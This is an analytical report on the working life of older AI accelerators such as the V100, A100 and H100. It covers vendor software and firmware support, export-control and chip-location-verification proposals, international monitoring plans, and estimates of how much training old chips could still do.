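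Customers who bought a chip late get much less software support. According to Boston's notice, the last V100s shipped in January 2022, so the final buyers got three years and seven months of new CUDA versions and will get six years and five months of driver fixes in total. The last A100s left the factory in December 2024. By the estimate above, their owners can expect between three and a half and almost five years of new CUDA versions.

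### AMD and Google

AMD has dropped chips sooner from ROCm, its counterpart to CUDA. It ended support for the MI25, a 2017 accelerator, after ROCm 4.5 in late 2021, about four and a half years after the chip's release. It stopped maintaining the 2018 MI50 in 2024, after about five and a half years. But ROCm is open source and the driver for AMD's chips is part of Linux, so outsiders can keep old chips working. Some hobbyists still run models on the MI50. Few data centres bought these early chips, and AMD may support its much more successful MI300 generation for longer.

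Google publishes no comparable timetable for its TPUs. It designs the chips, writes the compiler and runs most of the machines in its own data centres, so it can support a generation for as long as it wants to use it. Google runs seven generations side by side, which shows how long support can last when one company maintains every layer and pays for the electricity. Customers who rent TPUs have no older toolkit to fall back on if Google withdraws the machines.

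### Number formats the old chips lack

New models increasingly store and process their parameters in short number formats, which save memory and speed up arithmetic. NVIDIA introduced eight-bit floating-point arithmetic (FP8) with Hopper, and Blackwell added a four-bit version (FP4). The table gives NVIDIA's peak figures in TFLOPS.

| Chip | 16-bit | FP8 | FP4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 125 | – | – |
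| A100 | 312 | – | – |
| H100 | 989 | 1,979 | – |
| B200 | 2,250 | 4,500 | 9,000 |

At 16 bits, the B200 does about seven times as much arithmetic per second as the A100. With a model that tolerates FP4, it does 29 times as much.

An older chip can still run an FP8 or FP4 model, because software can first convert the numbers to 16 bits. The conversion loses no accuracy, since a 16-bit number can represent every FP8 value exactly. If the software converts each block of parameters just before use, the model stays compact in memory and the chip does its arithmetic at its usual 16-bit speed.

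If the software can't do that, the operator has to expand the whole model to 16 bits in advance. DeepSeek published its R1 model in FP8 with a script for this. The expanded model takes up 1,342 GB instead of 671 GB, so by the formula used earlier for Kimi K2.5 it needs 19 of the 80 GB A100s instead of ten. R1 uses about 37 billion parameters per token, and reading them at 16 bits limits one conversation to 28 tokens per second instead of 55 (2,039 GB/s ÷ 74 GB or 37 GB).

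Good serving software avoids most of this slowdown. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b with most of its parameters in a four-bit floating-point format, and the A100 ran it surprisingly well in Ornn's comparison. The A100's slow arithmetic matters more in training and in processing long prompts.

The V100 has a worse problem because it has no circuits for bfloat16, the 16-bit format most recent models use. Bfloat16 covers the same range as 32-bit numbers with less precision. The V100's own 16-bit format can't hold a number above 65,504, and some models produce larger values as they run, which turn into infinities and ruin the output. Running those models in 32 bits avoids this but doubles the memory they need and cuts the V100's peak arithmetic speed from 125 to 15.7 TFLOPS. In practice an operator would switch only the sensitive parts to 32 bits, which requires someone who can identify them.

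### What later software gave old chips

Software has also made old chips much faster. In 2023, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, tested their vLLM software on A100s, then three years old, and measured two to four times the throughput of earlier serving systems. The earlier systems reserved enough memory for the longest possible conversation, and most of it went unused. vLLM assigns memory in small blocks as each conversation grows, so more conversations fit on the same chip.

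NVIDIA's Jensen Huang uses this kind of improvement to argue that GPUs last longer than investors assume. After his keynote in Berlin on 21 October 2026, he told Yahoo Finance that hardware once expected to last four years might last eight or more, according to Yesky's *黄仁勋认为GPU折旧周期实际更长*. He also said NVIDIA had designed Vera Rubin to last seven to eight years. In August, after CoreWeave announced its A100 contract, he had credited CUDA with letting NVIDIA and outside developers keep improving chips already in use, according to World Journal's *耐用九年 輝達2020年出的A100表現仍強 黃仁勳：有助AI融資*.

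Huang's claim is plausible for supported life, and even a little cautious. The K80, P100 and V100 each got new CUDA versions for more than eight years after they were announced. But a chip bought three years after launch would get them for only about five years, and Huang was talking mainly about economic life, which depends on rental prices. He did not give a measurement of how much faster later software made the A100.

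Old chips benefit most from software improvements while a type of software is still immature, as serving software was in 2023. Later, engineers write their fastest routines for the newest hardware. The third version of FlashAttention, a widely used routine that reduces the data a model has to move to and from memory, was written specifically for Hopper, and A100s can't use it. Once an old chip's software stops changing, the chip gets no faster while newer chips continue to improve. If software made newer chips 20 percent faster each year, their speed relative to the old chip would rise by 73 percent in three years (1.2³ ≈ 1.73).

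Huang has a financial interest in the eight-year figure. Yesky reports that NVIDIA guarantees part of the chips' resale value in some financing deals, which helps customers such as CoreWeave borrow more cheaply. This gives NVIDIA a reason to exaggerate how long its chips last, but also a reason to support them for that long, because ending software support early would lower the value of chips it has guaranteed.

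### Running on a frozen stack

When support ends, an owner can keep using the last set of versions that work together. For the V100, that means driver branch 580, a CUDA 12 toolkit and PyTorch 2.14, on a version of Linux that the driver supports. The owner can pack everything above the driver into a container, a sealed bundle of software that runs the same way on any suitable server. A model that works in such a container in 2026 should still work in 2032 if the hardware does too.

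New models are harder to run because their developers publish code for current versions of vLLM or Transformers, the most common library for running open models, and those versions eventually require a newer PyTorch than the frozen one. An engineer then has to compile the newer version for the old chip or rewrite the model's code for the old software. This takes hours for small changes but can take weeks for a model with a new kind of layer. The program llama.cpp avoids much of this work because it doesn't depend on PyTorch and users can compile it with an old toolkit, though it suits small installations better than busy commercial ones.

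The cost per chip of maintaining unsupported software depends on the size of the fleet. Suppose support for the A100 had already ended and keeping its software working took half the time of an engineer who costs $200,000 a year. That would cost $1,250 per GPU a year in a fleet of 80 and $12.50 in a fleet of 8,000. An A100 earns about $6,570 a year after running costs ($0.75 an hour × 8,760 hours), so the software work would take 19 percent of those earnings in the small fleet and about 0.2 percent in the large one.

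A frozen stack also becomes less secure, starting with the layers above the driver. PyTorch and vLLM have had flaws that let an attacker run code on the server, and their developers fixed them only in newer versions. One PyTorch flaw, disclosed in 2025 and fixed in version 2.6, let a malicious model file run code even in the loading mode meant to prevent it. An operator that stays on PyTorch 2.14 won't get fixes for flaws found later unless its engineers compile a newer version or copy the fixes into the old one.

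Driver fixes continue for longer, but NVIDIA doesn't intend to fix new vulnerabilities in branch 580 after June 2028. It fixes driver vulnerabilities several times a year, and some of these vulnerabilities let an ordinary program take control of the whole server. A company that runs its own models on V100s can limit the danger by keeping the servers off the internet and using only code and model files it trusts. A cloud provider that rents out the same chips can't do this, because its customers run whatever they like.

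An operator with a frozen software stack can therefore keep serving established models to its own staff or customers for years, but would struggle to rent out bare GPUs. Banks, hospitals and governments often require supported software in their contracts, so even a careful operator can't sell to some of them.

### Firmware that only the vendor can issue

An owner can compile PyTorch or patch parts of a driver, but nobody outside NVIDIA can change the firmware. NVIDIA signs each firmware file with a secret key, and the chip checks the signature with a matching public key when it starts. If even one bit of the file has changed, the chip rejects it, and only the secret key can produce a new valid signature. Newer chips can also permanently record the lowest version they will accept, so an owner can't go back to an older file that NVIDIA has ruled out.

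In 2014, NVIDIA began requiring signed firmware on some of its graphics cards, and it didn't release the signed files that control clock speed. Nouveau, an open-source driver for NVIDIA cards, could therefore run them only at their low startup speed, and its developers couldn't write a substitute for the missing files. They could raise the speed on Turing and later cards only after NVIDIA published suitable firmware in 2022.

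NVIDIA has published the source code of its Linux driver modules for Turing and later chips, so owners of A100s and H100s could keep those modules working after support ends. V100 owners can't, because their chip needs the closed-source version.

Firmware and driver versions can also depend on each other. According to NVIDIA's release notes, some Hopper boards won't start under driver branch 595 unless the owner installs newer firmware. Most owners get it from NVIDIA or the server's maker. An owner in China with a smuggled H100 may have to find a copy elsewhere, though the chip's signature check accepts a genuine file from any source. Staying on branch 580 avoids the problem until June 2028.

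The signature check lets NVIDIA control which firmware a chip accepts. NVIDIA could add restrictions through an update, but the owner would have to install it. Firmware and drivers already on a server normally have no expiry date, so an operator that stopped updating its software and disconnected its servers from the internet could run them for as long as the hardware lasted.

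## Which rules reach chips that are already installed?

NVIDIA can change how an installed chip behaves only if the owner installs the update. Governments also have limited control over installed chips, because most rules on AI chips apply at the border or the point of sale, and an A100 delivered in 2021 passed both years ago. A government can still reach that chip when its owner sells it, rents it to a new customer, installs new software, admits an inspector, takes public money or has to meet an energy standard. The table shows how each of these applies to an A100 whose owner neither sells nor moves it.

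| Route | Example | Does it reach the A100? |
|---|---|---|
| Sale or move | US Chip Security Act, awaiting a final vote in early December 2026 | Not until the owner sells or moves it |
| New customer | US rule on remote access, November 2026 | Yes, if it is abroad and starts serving a Chinese company |
| Software | NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence | No, because the software supports only newer chips |
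| Inspection | Draft international agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute | Yes, in a cluster above the size limit |
| Funding order | China's 2025 guidance for state-funded data centres | In some unfinished projects |
| Energy standard | China's efficiency rules for data centres | Probably only if the owner expands the site |

### The Chip Security Act

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, but smugglers get around the restrictions. A distributor or shell company typically imports the GPUs legally into a third country such as Malaysia, relabels them and ships them on to China, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. Shipments range from a handful of GPUs to 10,000.

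Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to catch this trade, and members of both parties introduced a matching bill in the House. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved its version 42–0 on 26 March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's bill-tracking page, *Chip Security Act*. Supporters then tried to attach the Act to the annual defence bill. By November the Senate's version of that bill included the Act, but the Trump administration hadn't endorsed it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

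In early December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval the Act needed to enter the final defence package, according to unnamed people cited by Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. They also said negotiators had changed the bill very little. The negotiators had not yet released the text. Both chambers still had to pass the package, as they have every year for half a century, and the president had to sign it.

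In June, the House sponsor, Bill Huizenga, offered a detailed text, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), though the final wording may differ. It covers data-centre chips in the Commerce Department's export categories for advanced computing. Within a year of the Act becoming law, the department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for every such chip that is exported, re-exported from one foreign country to another, or transferred within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to allow reliable checks on whether the chip has gone illegally to a country of concern. If the president signed the Act in December 2026, the requirement would start by December 2027.

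The department could accept periodic on-site audits, or periodic statements in which a US-headquartered company or another trusted entity says it still controls all its chips. It could also accept "ping-based" location checks, in which a trusted server exchanges signals with the chip, or any other method that gives enough confidence. It could set different requirements for different regions and companies. The department wouldn't have to require new hardware, a kill switch that disables the chip, or geofencing, which stops a chip from working outside a set area. Chips in the United States are exempt.

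A marked-up draft from July 2025, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), shows that the original bill was stricter. The original gave the department 180 days and required exporters to fit each chip with location verification. It also required the department to study ways of modifying the functions of illegally acquired chips, which could have included disabling them. Huizenga's text does not require this study.

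### What the Act asks of chips sold earlier

The Act makes no exception for old chips, but its main requirement applies only to transactions. If a company in Malaysia bought A100s in 2021 and keeps them, it has no new duty. If it sells them to another Malaysian company in 2028, the chips need a mechanism, because the sale is an in-country transfer, which US export law defines as a change of end user or end use within a foreign country. Moving a working module between the company's own servers to replace a failed one changes neither the end user nor the end use, so operators could probably still use donor servers for repairs.

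The same applies to the 9,600 A100s that a vendor listed on eBay. If they are in the United States, an American buyer could install them without any mechanism, but a buyer abroad would need one.

Some older chips, such as the V100, fall outside the Act completely. The export category for the most powerful chips starts at a score of 4,800. A chip's score is its TFLOPS multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The A100 scores 4,992 (312 × 16), just above the threshold, and the V100 scores 2,000 (125 × 16). A lower tier covers some chips that score 1,600 or more, but at the V100's score it covers only chips with more than 3.2 points per square millimetre of silicon. The V100 has about 2.5 (2,000 ÷ 815).

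The Act would also give the Commerce Department power to verify the location and ownership of any covered chip that "has been exported", and to keep a record of each chip's location and user. Huizenga's wording sets no earliest date, so the department could apparently check A100s that left the United States in 2020. But it could demand information for the record only from people involved with chips that are currently being exported or transferred. For other chips, it would depend on old paperwork, tips and inspections.

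Audits need nothing from the chip, so they suit old hardware best, but critics also consider them the easiest option to evade. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the act's text specifies "periodic" audits, not random ones, so an owner who knew an audit was coming could rearrange the evidence. Rehman has no legal training, but the point is sound, and nuclear inspectors make short-notice visits for this reason. The department could still require short-notice audits in its regulations.

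### When the customer changes

A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 can apply to chips that are already installed. According to *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026), a data-centre operator abroad that takes on a Chinese-headquartered customer may need a licence if it provides a lot of computing power, even from covered chips it already has.

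The rule doesn't stop the chips from running, but it excludes some potential renters. This affects the chips' economic life only if other customers become scarce, which they weren't in late 2026. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, expects the rule to affect mainly businesses in Southeast Asian countries such as Malaysia and Singapore.

Governments can also reach installed equipment by restricting maintenance. The Match Act, which is in the same defence package as the Chip Security Act, restricts sales of chipmaking machines to China. One version would have stopped companies such as the Dutch manufacturer ASML from servicing certain machines that customers already have. Eastland reports that negotiators softened this to require US permission instead. Official repair of restricted GPUs in China is already illegal, but owners can manage without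 it by using independent workshops there.

### Locating a chip by delay

Satellite navigation is a poor way to locate a chip because its signals often can't get through data-centre walls and are easy to fake, as AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains. The main alternative is to measure how long the chip takes to answer a message.

A "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and returns the result. The landmark checks the signature and records the round-trip time. No signal travels faster than light, and in optical fibre light covers about 200,000 km per second, so

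maximum distance = 200,000 km/s × round-trip time ÷ 2

A reply that arrives after 2 milliseconds means the chip is within about 200 km of the landmark. If the owner had moved the chip from Malaysia to Shenzhen, some 2,600 km from a landmark in Singapore, the round trip over fibre would take at least 26 milliseconds. Slow networks and busy chips lengthen the delay, which can make a chip look farther away than it is but never closer. A slow reply is a reason to investigate, and a fast one is good evidence that the chip is nearby.

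The landmark needs to know which chip sent the fast reply, because any computer nearby could reply quickly on behalf of a GPU that had left the country. The signature prevents this, since only the real chip holds the signing key. The key is also the method's main weak point, because a well-resourced owner who extracted it could fake the chip's location. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, MIRI, 2024) describes protecting the key as the central security problem.

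The method is much less precise than satellite navigation. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University puts the method's accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to tell whether a chip is in Malaysia or mainland China, but not which building it is in.

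Researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank that favours the method, estimate that the firmware update would cost less than $1 million. They think the network would need 100 to 500 landmark servers at roughly $25,000 a year each, for a total of $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Spread over a million tracked GPUs, the higher figure is $12.50 per GPU a year. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (September 2026) is less optimistic, calling the cost "feasible but non-trivial" and recommending adding physical inspections to follow up suspicious results.

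### Which generations can prove their identity

NVIDIA's Hopper generation introduced confidential computing, which protects data while a GPU processes it. The feature relies on a key in each chip that lets a remote party verify the chip's identity. Older chips check the signature on their own firmware, but NVIDIA doesn't appear to offer a way for a remote server to verify the identity of an A100 or V100.

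Transformer reports that developers have demonstrated delay-based verification on H100s, with landmarks running on Google's ordinary cloud service. If existing cloud servers are good enough, the landmark network could be cheaper than IAPS estimated. The article doesn't say how many chips were tested or how accurate the results were, so the demonstration is evidence that the method can work on H100s, but little evidence that it would work across thousands of chips or against an owner who wants it to fail.

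NVIDIA has its own free GPU monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence. The customer installs a small program on each server, which reports temperatures, errors, software versions and other data to NVIDIA. The program is read-only, so it can't change a server's settings or switch anything off. NVIDIA described it as optional in December 2025, but on 30 November 2026 the company announced that specialist GPU clouds outside the United States would have to install it.

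NVIDIA's location-tracking tool estimates where a GPU is from server data and communication delay, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). NVIDIA lists support for Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, but it offers attestation, the cryptographic proof that a GPU is genuine and unmodified, only for Blackwell and Vera Rubin.

| Generation | Can prove its identity remotely | Fleet Intelligence | Audits |
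|---|---|---|---|
| V100 (Volta) | Apparently not | Not supported | Possible |
| A100 (Ampere) | Apparently not | Not supported | Possible |
| H100, H200 (Hopper) | Yes | Monitoring only | Possible |
| B200, B300 (Blackwell) | Yes | Monitoring and attestation | Possible |
| Rubin | Yes | Monitoring and attestation | Possible |

The H100 lacks only the software, which NVIDIA could presumably add. NVIDIA doesn't explain why it left out Hopper, the H100's generation. The A100 has no built-in secure identity, and an update probably can't add one.

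Fleet Intelligence covered more than 100,000 GPUs when NVIDIA announced the new requirement, about 0.5 percent of the 20.2 million AI chips that Epoch AI counted worldwide. NVIDIA gave no start date, according to Voltgrid News, and disclosed no penalties for refusing, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. Still, a cloud company that refused might not get its next order of GPUs. That would not deter someone running smuggled H100s on a frozen software stack, who doesn't buy from NVIDIA and can leave the program uninstalled.

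### Objections and replies

The industry's main practical objection is that nobody has tested location checks at scale. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which counts NVIDIA as a member, opposed the Act in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a physicist and cosponsor, said NVIDIA staff had told him tracking was feasible. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), he recalled their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this", though they never put it in writing, and NVIDIA didn't respond to requests for comment. Two weeks later, NVIDIA made its own location tool compulsory for some customers, which made his account easier to believe. The association may still be right that tracking millions of chips, some with hostile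 owners, is much harder than monitoring chips whose owners cooperate.

NVIDIA has also argued that kill switches and backdoors (hidden access routes) would weaken everyone's security because attackers could find them too. Supporters reply that the Act requires neither. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* overstates this by claiming that the bill "explicitly forbids" them. Huizenga's text only rules out reading the Act as an instruction to require a kill switch, and it leaves the Commerce Department's other legal powers unchanged. Still, a location check doesn't need to control the chip or see its data.

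A new signing service adds code that attackers could target, and Huizenga's text requires the department to study whether later, stronger mechanisms would create new vulnerabilities. The risk is slightly different for old chips, because a location program on an A100 server would need security fixes for as long as the server ran, including the years after NVIDIA stopped updating the driver it runs on.

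Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that a chip's location means little without knowing who is using the chip and for what. For example, a forbidden customer can use a GPU over the internet while it sits in Singapore, where it is allowed to be. The remote-access rule covers that case, so the objection is more a reason to have both the location rule and the remote-access rule than to have neither.

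Location tracking could also hurt sales, because foreign governments may distrust chips that report their location and buyers could turn to Chinese suppliers such as Huawei. Transformer notes that Huawei's chips remain far behind in quality and scale, which limits the risk for now. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank, also said there that tracking makes sense only while Washington wants to restrict China's access to chips.

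CSET's researchers support location checks but think the checks' shortcomings have received too little attention. They recommend making one body responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after several resales. This would help most with older hardware, since the original exporter may have lost touch with a chip by its third owner. They also want an independent organisation to run the landmark servers. Fleet Intelligence doesn't meet that standard, because NVIDIA both sells the chips and runs the service that checks them.

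### China's orders and energy rules

In November 2025 Reuters reported, citing unnamed sources, that Chinese officials had told data centres with any state funding to use only Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30 percent complete had to remove any installed foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them. Officials would decide on more advanced projects case by case. Reuters couldn't establish whether the order applied nationwide.

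If the report is right, this is a rare case of a government ordering the removal of installed accelerators. But the 30 percent limit exempts data centres that are already operating, so the order mainly affects new chips in partly built ones. There seems to be no public count of the GPUs removed. Removed chips can still work, and a private company in China would have good reason to buy them. A100 rents in eastern China were still rising in October 2026, which suggests that the order hasn't ended demand for older NVIDIA chips.

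In March 2025 the Financial Times reported that China's planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, was advising companies to use chips that met strict efficiency requirements when they built or expanded data centres. NVIDIA's H20, a Hopper chip slowed down to satisfy US export limits, didn't meet them. It delivers 148 TFLOPS of 16-bit arithmetic at up to 400 W, or 0.37 TFLOPS per watt, which is less than the 2017 V100 (0.42) and about half as much as the A100 (0.78).

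Whether a chip passes a standard depends on what the standard measures. The H20 kept its fast memory, and its bandwidth of 4 TB/s equals 10 GB/s per watt, compared with 8 for the B200. A standard based on arithmetic would reject the H20, while one based on how quickly a chip generates text might rank it near the top. If a regulator applied the arithmetic standard to running sites, every V100 would also have to be retired, although some may do useful work on small models.

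According to the Financial Times, officials hadn't strictly enforced the efficiency rules, and Chinese companies kept buying the H20. Politics then mattered more than the efficiency rules. The United States stopped H20 sales in April 2025 and allowed them again in July. At the end of July, China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA over suspected tracking and backdoor risks in the chip. Eastland reports that NVIDIA has since stopped selling the H200 under licence as well, though it still earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in the region in the three months to October 2026. None of these decisions shut down GPUs already running, but they gave Chinese owners a stronger reason to keep them.

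### Gathering old chips into monitored sites

The most far-reaching proposal is a 2025 draft international agreement from MIRI, a research organisation that wants governments to stop the development of superhuman AI. It would require owners to move any cluster of AI chips with more computing power than 16 H100s into a monitored facility, regardless of when they bought the chips.

The limit is low, but it takes more old chips than new ones to reach it. It equals the 16-bit performance of 16 H100s, or 15,824 TFLOPS. An owner could run six servers with eight A100s each (48 × 312 = 14,976 TFLOPS), but a seventh would exceed the limit. With V100s, the owner could run 15 such servers (120 × 125 = 15,000 TFLOPS). A single server with eight B200s exceeds the limit, at 18,000 TFLOPS.

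*How to Catch a GPU* (2026), by Raymond Koopmanschap and Otto Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, compares eight plans for international control. Seven include on-site inspectors, and four include kill switches. Only MIRI's draft would gather chips into monitored sites, where cameras would watch the hardware and inspectors would have access to it. The operator would have to power off any chips whose activity inspectors couldn't verify, and inspectors would check that they stayed off.

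That last provision would probably burden old accelerators most. Koopmanschap and Barten think monitoring can work chip by chip partly because they limit it to AI accelerators, which in their view excludes older chips without built-in security. But the A100 and V100 are AI accelerators, and they lack the identity features of later generations. Monitoring them would have to rely on outside measurements such as power draw and network traffic, and Koopmanschap and Barten call it an open question whether these cover every case.

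Moving the chips would cost money too. A monitored site has limited power and cooling, and its operator would want to fill it with the newest hardware first, so an owner of A100s might give them up even if the inspectors did not object to them.

Finding undeclared chips is the weakest part of such a plan. Satellites can reliably spot a data centre above about 10 MW, according to Koopmanschap and Barten, but two H100 servers at the MIRI limit draw only about 20 kW, some 500 times less. Sales records are more useful. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips it counted to the companies that own them. Another 1.1 million were in China, and about 3.4 million belonged to other owners, some of them unknown. Records are likely to be worst for chips that have changed owners several times, which are mostly old.

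### Adding controls after delivery

Scher and Thiergart sort their proposals partly by how soon a government could use them. Inspectors could immediately begin visiting data centres, counting chips and setting up cameras to make sure none are removed. This works for chips of any generation, but the owner has to let the inspectors in.

Chips without a secure identity could get a second processor beside them that proves its own location. A more ambitious version, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, would put the accelerator and a secure processor inside an enclosure that destroys the chip if someone tampers with it. The processor could record what is in the chip's memory or control which other chips it can communicate with. Scher and Thiergart wrote in November 2024 that engineers could probably design and test one form of this in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips.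 There seems to be no public evidence that anyone has done so on a commercial fleet.

The price of a retrofit wouldn't necessarily drive old chips out of service. An A100 earns about $6,570 a year after running costs, so a $1,000 retrofit would pay for itself in about two months if customers required it. The tamper-proof enclosure might cause more trouble, because technicians couldn't open it to swap a module, fan or heat sink. Each repair would need an authorised workshop or an inspector, so a fault that used to take minutes to fix could put eight GPUs out of service for days.

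Another option needs only small changes to existing equipment. Scher and Thiergart suggest groups of, say, 128 chips with fast links inside the group and a very slow connection to everything else. Such a group could still serve text to users, which needs little outside traffic, but it couldn't efficiently join a larger training run, which requires chips to exchange huge amounts of data. Old A100s already mostly serve users rather than train large models, so the limit would affect their owners little. Inspectors would still need access to the site to check that nobody had added faster cables.

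Most of the other mechanisms need years of research. Scher and Thiergart also warn that developers may become able to train a model across many small sites, so governments might have to monitor clusters that look harmless today.

### European rules that could keep servers running

The European Union's environmental design rules for servers and storage products, Regulation 2019/424, help older hardware by requiring manufacturers to keep the latest firmware available for at least eight years after they sell the last unit of a model. The rules apply to products sold since March 2020 and require security updates to be free. Their definition of firmware includes the code for a server's components, so they seem to cover the firmware on its accelerators. They cover an ordinary eight-GPU server, which has two CPUs, but exclude some other types, such as servers with more than four processor sockets.

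If Cisco sold its H100 servers in the EU until the last shipments in October 2025, it would have to keep their firmware available there until October 2033, more than three years after its own support contracts end. But it would only have to provide the latest existing version, and the regulation doesn't clearly require anyone to write new fixes. The regulation will therefore help an owner who needs a genuine firmware file for a replacement board more than one who needs protection from a newly found flaw. It doesn't cover drivers or CUDA, and NVIDIA decides when support for those ends.

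The regulation bans fastenings and seals that would stop a technician from removing certain parts, including memory, power supplies and graphics or expansion cards. The ban covers parts that come out of a server, which excludes HBM stacks sealed inside a package. The regulation doesn't require manufacturers to stock spares, so it won't lead to new A100 modules being made.

The regulation exempts servers with built-in accelerators from its idle power limits and minimum efficiency requirements, so the EU has no standard in those two areas that would force old GPUs out of use. Under these rules, a European owner of A100 servers can keep running them for as long as the hardware lasts.

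## If only new chips carried controls, how long would the old ones matter?

Suppose every accelerator made after a certain date had built-in controls, such as a way to prove its location or an operating licence its owner had to renew, while chips already delivered stayed as they were. Within about three years, the old chips would probably supply only a small share of the world's AI computing power. But most of them would still work, and a large cluster of them could train a model of GPT-4's size in weeks.

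Whether that matters depends on the purpose of the controls. A government trying to keep its own companies ahead of foreign rivals cares about the old chips' share of the total, while one trying to stop anyone from training a certain kind of model cares about how much the old chips can do, whatever their share.

### How many would survive

If owners can't get spares, the number of working chips after t years is

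survivors = starting number × (1 − r)^t

where r is the annual replacement rate. The table uses the same three rates as the estimate for donor servers.

| Annual replacement rate | Working after 3 years | After 6 years | After 10 years | Years until half have failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 97% | 94% | 90% | 69 |
| 3% | 91% | 83% | 74% | 23 |
| 9% | 75% | 57% | 39% | 7 |

The 69 and 23 years show how slowly ordinary failures reduce the stock. They aren't forecasts, because wear would probably raise the failure rate long before then. Repairs would slow the decline further. If workshops fixed half of failed chips, a 9 percent annual failure rate would fall to 4.5 percent, and 76 percent of the chips would survive six years instead of 57 percent.

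### A shrinking share

Epoch AI counts computing power in H100-equivalents. It divides each chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's, so an A100 counts as about 0.32. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world total at more than 15 million in January 2026.

Growth in AI computing capacity has slowed since the boom that followed ChatGPT. Epoch AI had earlier estimated growth of 3.3-fold a year since 2022, but its *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. The capacity sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly 6-fold in 2023. Epoch AI sees signs of further slowing, but they aren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's Rubin chips.

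If the total grows by a factor of g each year, today's chips will make up this share of it after t years:

share = (1 − r)^t ÷ g^t

The table assumes that 3 percent of the old chips fail each year.

| Yearly growth in total computing power | Share after 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3-fold | 29% | 2.5% | 0.2% |
| 3-fold | 32% | 3.4% | 0.4% |
| 2.6-fold | 37% | 5.2% | 0.7% |
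| 1.5-fold | 65% | 27% | 11% |
| No new chips | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Growth in the total reduces the old chips' share far more than failures do. If the total tripled every year, their share after three years would be 3.4 percent with failures and 3.7 percent without them.

An individual generation loses its share more slowly, because NVIDIA keeps selling it for several years after launch. When NVIDIA's total was growing 2.3-fold a year, Epoch AI found that older generations tended to fall below half of the cumulative total about four years after launch.

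The rows differ only in how many new chips other people buy. In every row, 91 percent of the old chips still work after three years and can do the same calculations as before.

### What the survivors could train

Chips rarely reach their peak speed during training. Meta reported that its largest Llama 3 model took 3.8 × 10^25 operations and 30.84 million H100-hours, which is about 35 percent of the H100's peak 16-bit rate. At that utilisation, 16,384 H100s can do in a year

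16,384 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.35 × 31,536,000 seconds ≈ 1.8 × 10^26 operations

or about 4.9 × 10^23 a day. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2.1 × 10^25 operations, so the cluster could match it in 43 days.

The table compares this cluster with the 9,600 A100s that a vendor listed on eBay. The figures for DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b come from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), the MIRI draft that would gather chips into monitored sites and ban training runs above 10^24 operations. The last row is the training run for xAI's Grok 4, the largest known to Epoch AI when it compiled its figures.

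| Training run | Operations | 16,384 H100s | 9,600 A100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit in the MIRI draft | 10^24 | 2 days | 11 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4 × 10^24 | 8 days | 44 days |
| gpt-oss-120b | 5 × 10^24 | 10 days | 55 days |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 43 days | 232 days |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | 2.8 years | 15 years |

Ten years of failures would lengthen these times only moderately. At a 3 percent annual failure rate, about 12,100 of the H100s would remain, and they would take 58 days to match GPT-4. At 9 percent, about 6,400 would remain and take 110 days.

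Old clusters can't match those of the largest developers, though. The biggest site on Epoch AI's list has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s, 43 times that of this cluster. A developer limited to old chips could repeat what others had done, but only years later.

That delay may shrink as training methods improve. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes falling compute requirements as the most widely discussed structural threat to governing AI through hardware. If the computation needed for a given result halved every year, a model as capable as Grok 4 would take about 1.6 × 10^25 operations after five years. The 14,100 H100s still working at a 3 percent failure rate could train it in 37 days.

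The main reason to worry about the amount of old computing power, as well as its share, is that if a model becomes dangerous at some fixed level of ability, old chips will eventually be able to reach it. But the owners of newer chips will have reached that level earlier and had time to prepare defences. Old accelerators also aren't the only way to run such models. According to *Epoch AI's top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, the best open models that run on a single consumer GPU trail the frontier by a year or less. Controls on data-centre chips would therefore do more to limit who can train a new model than who can use a released one.

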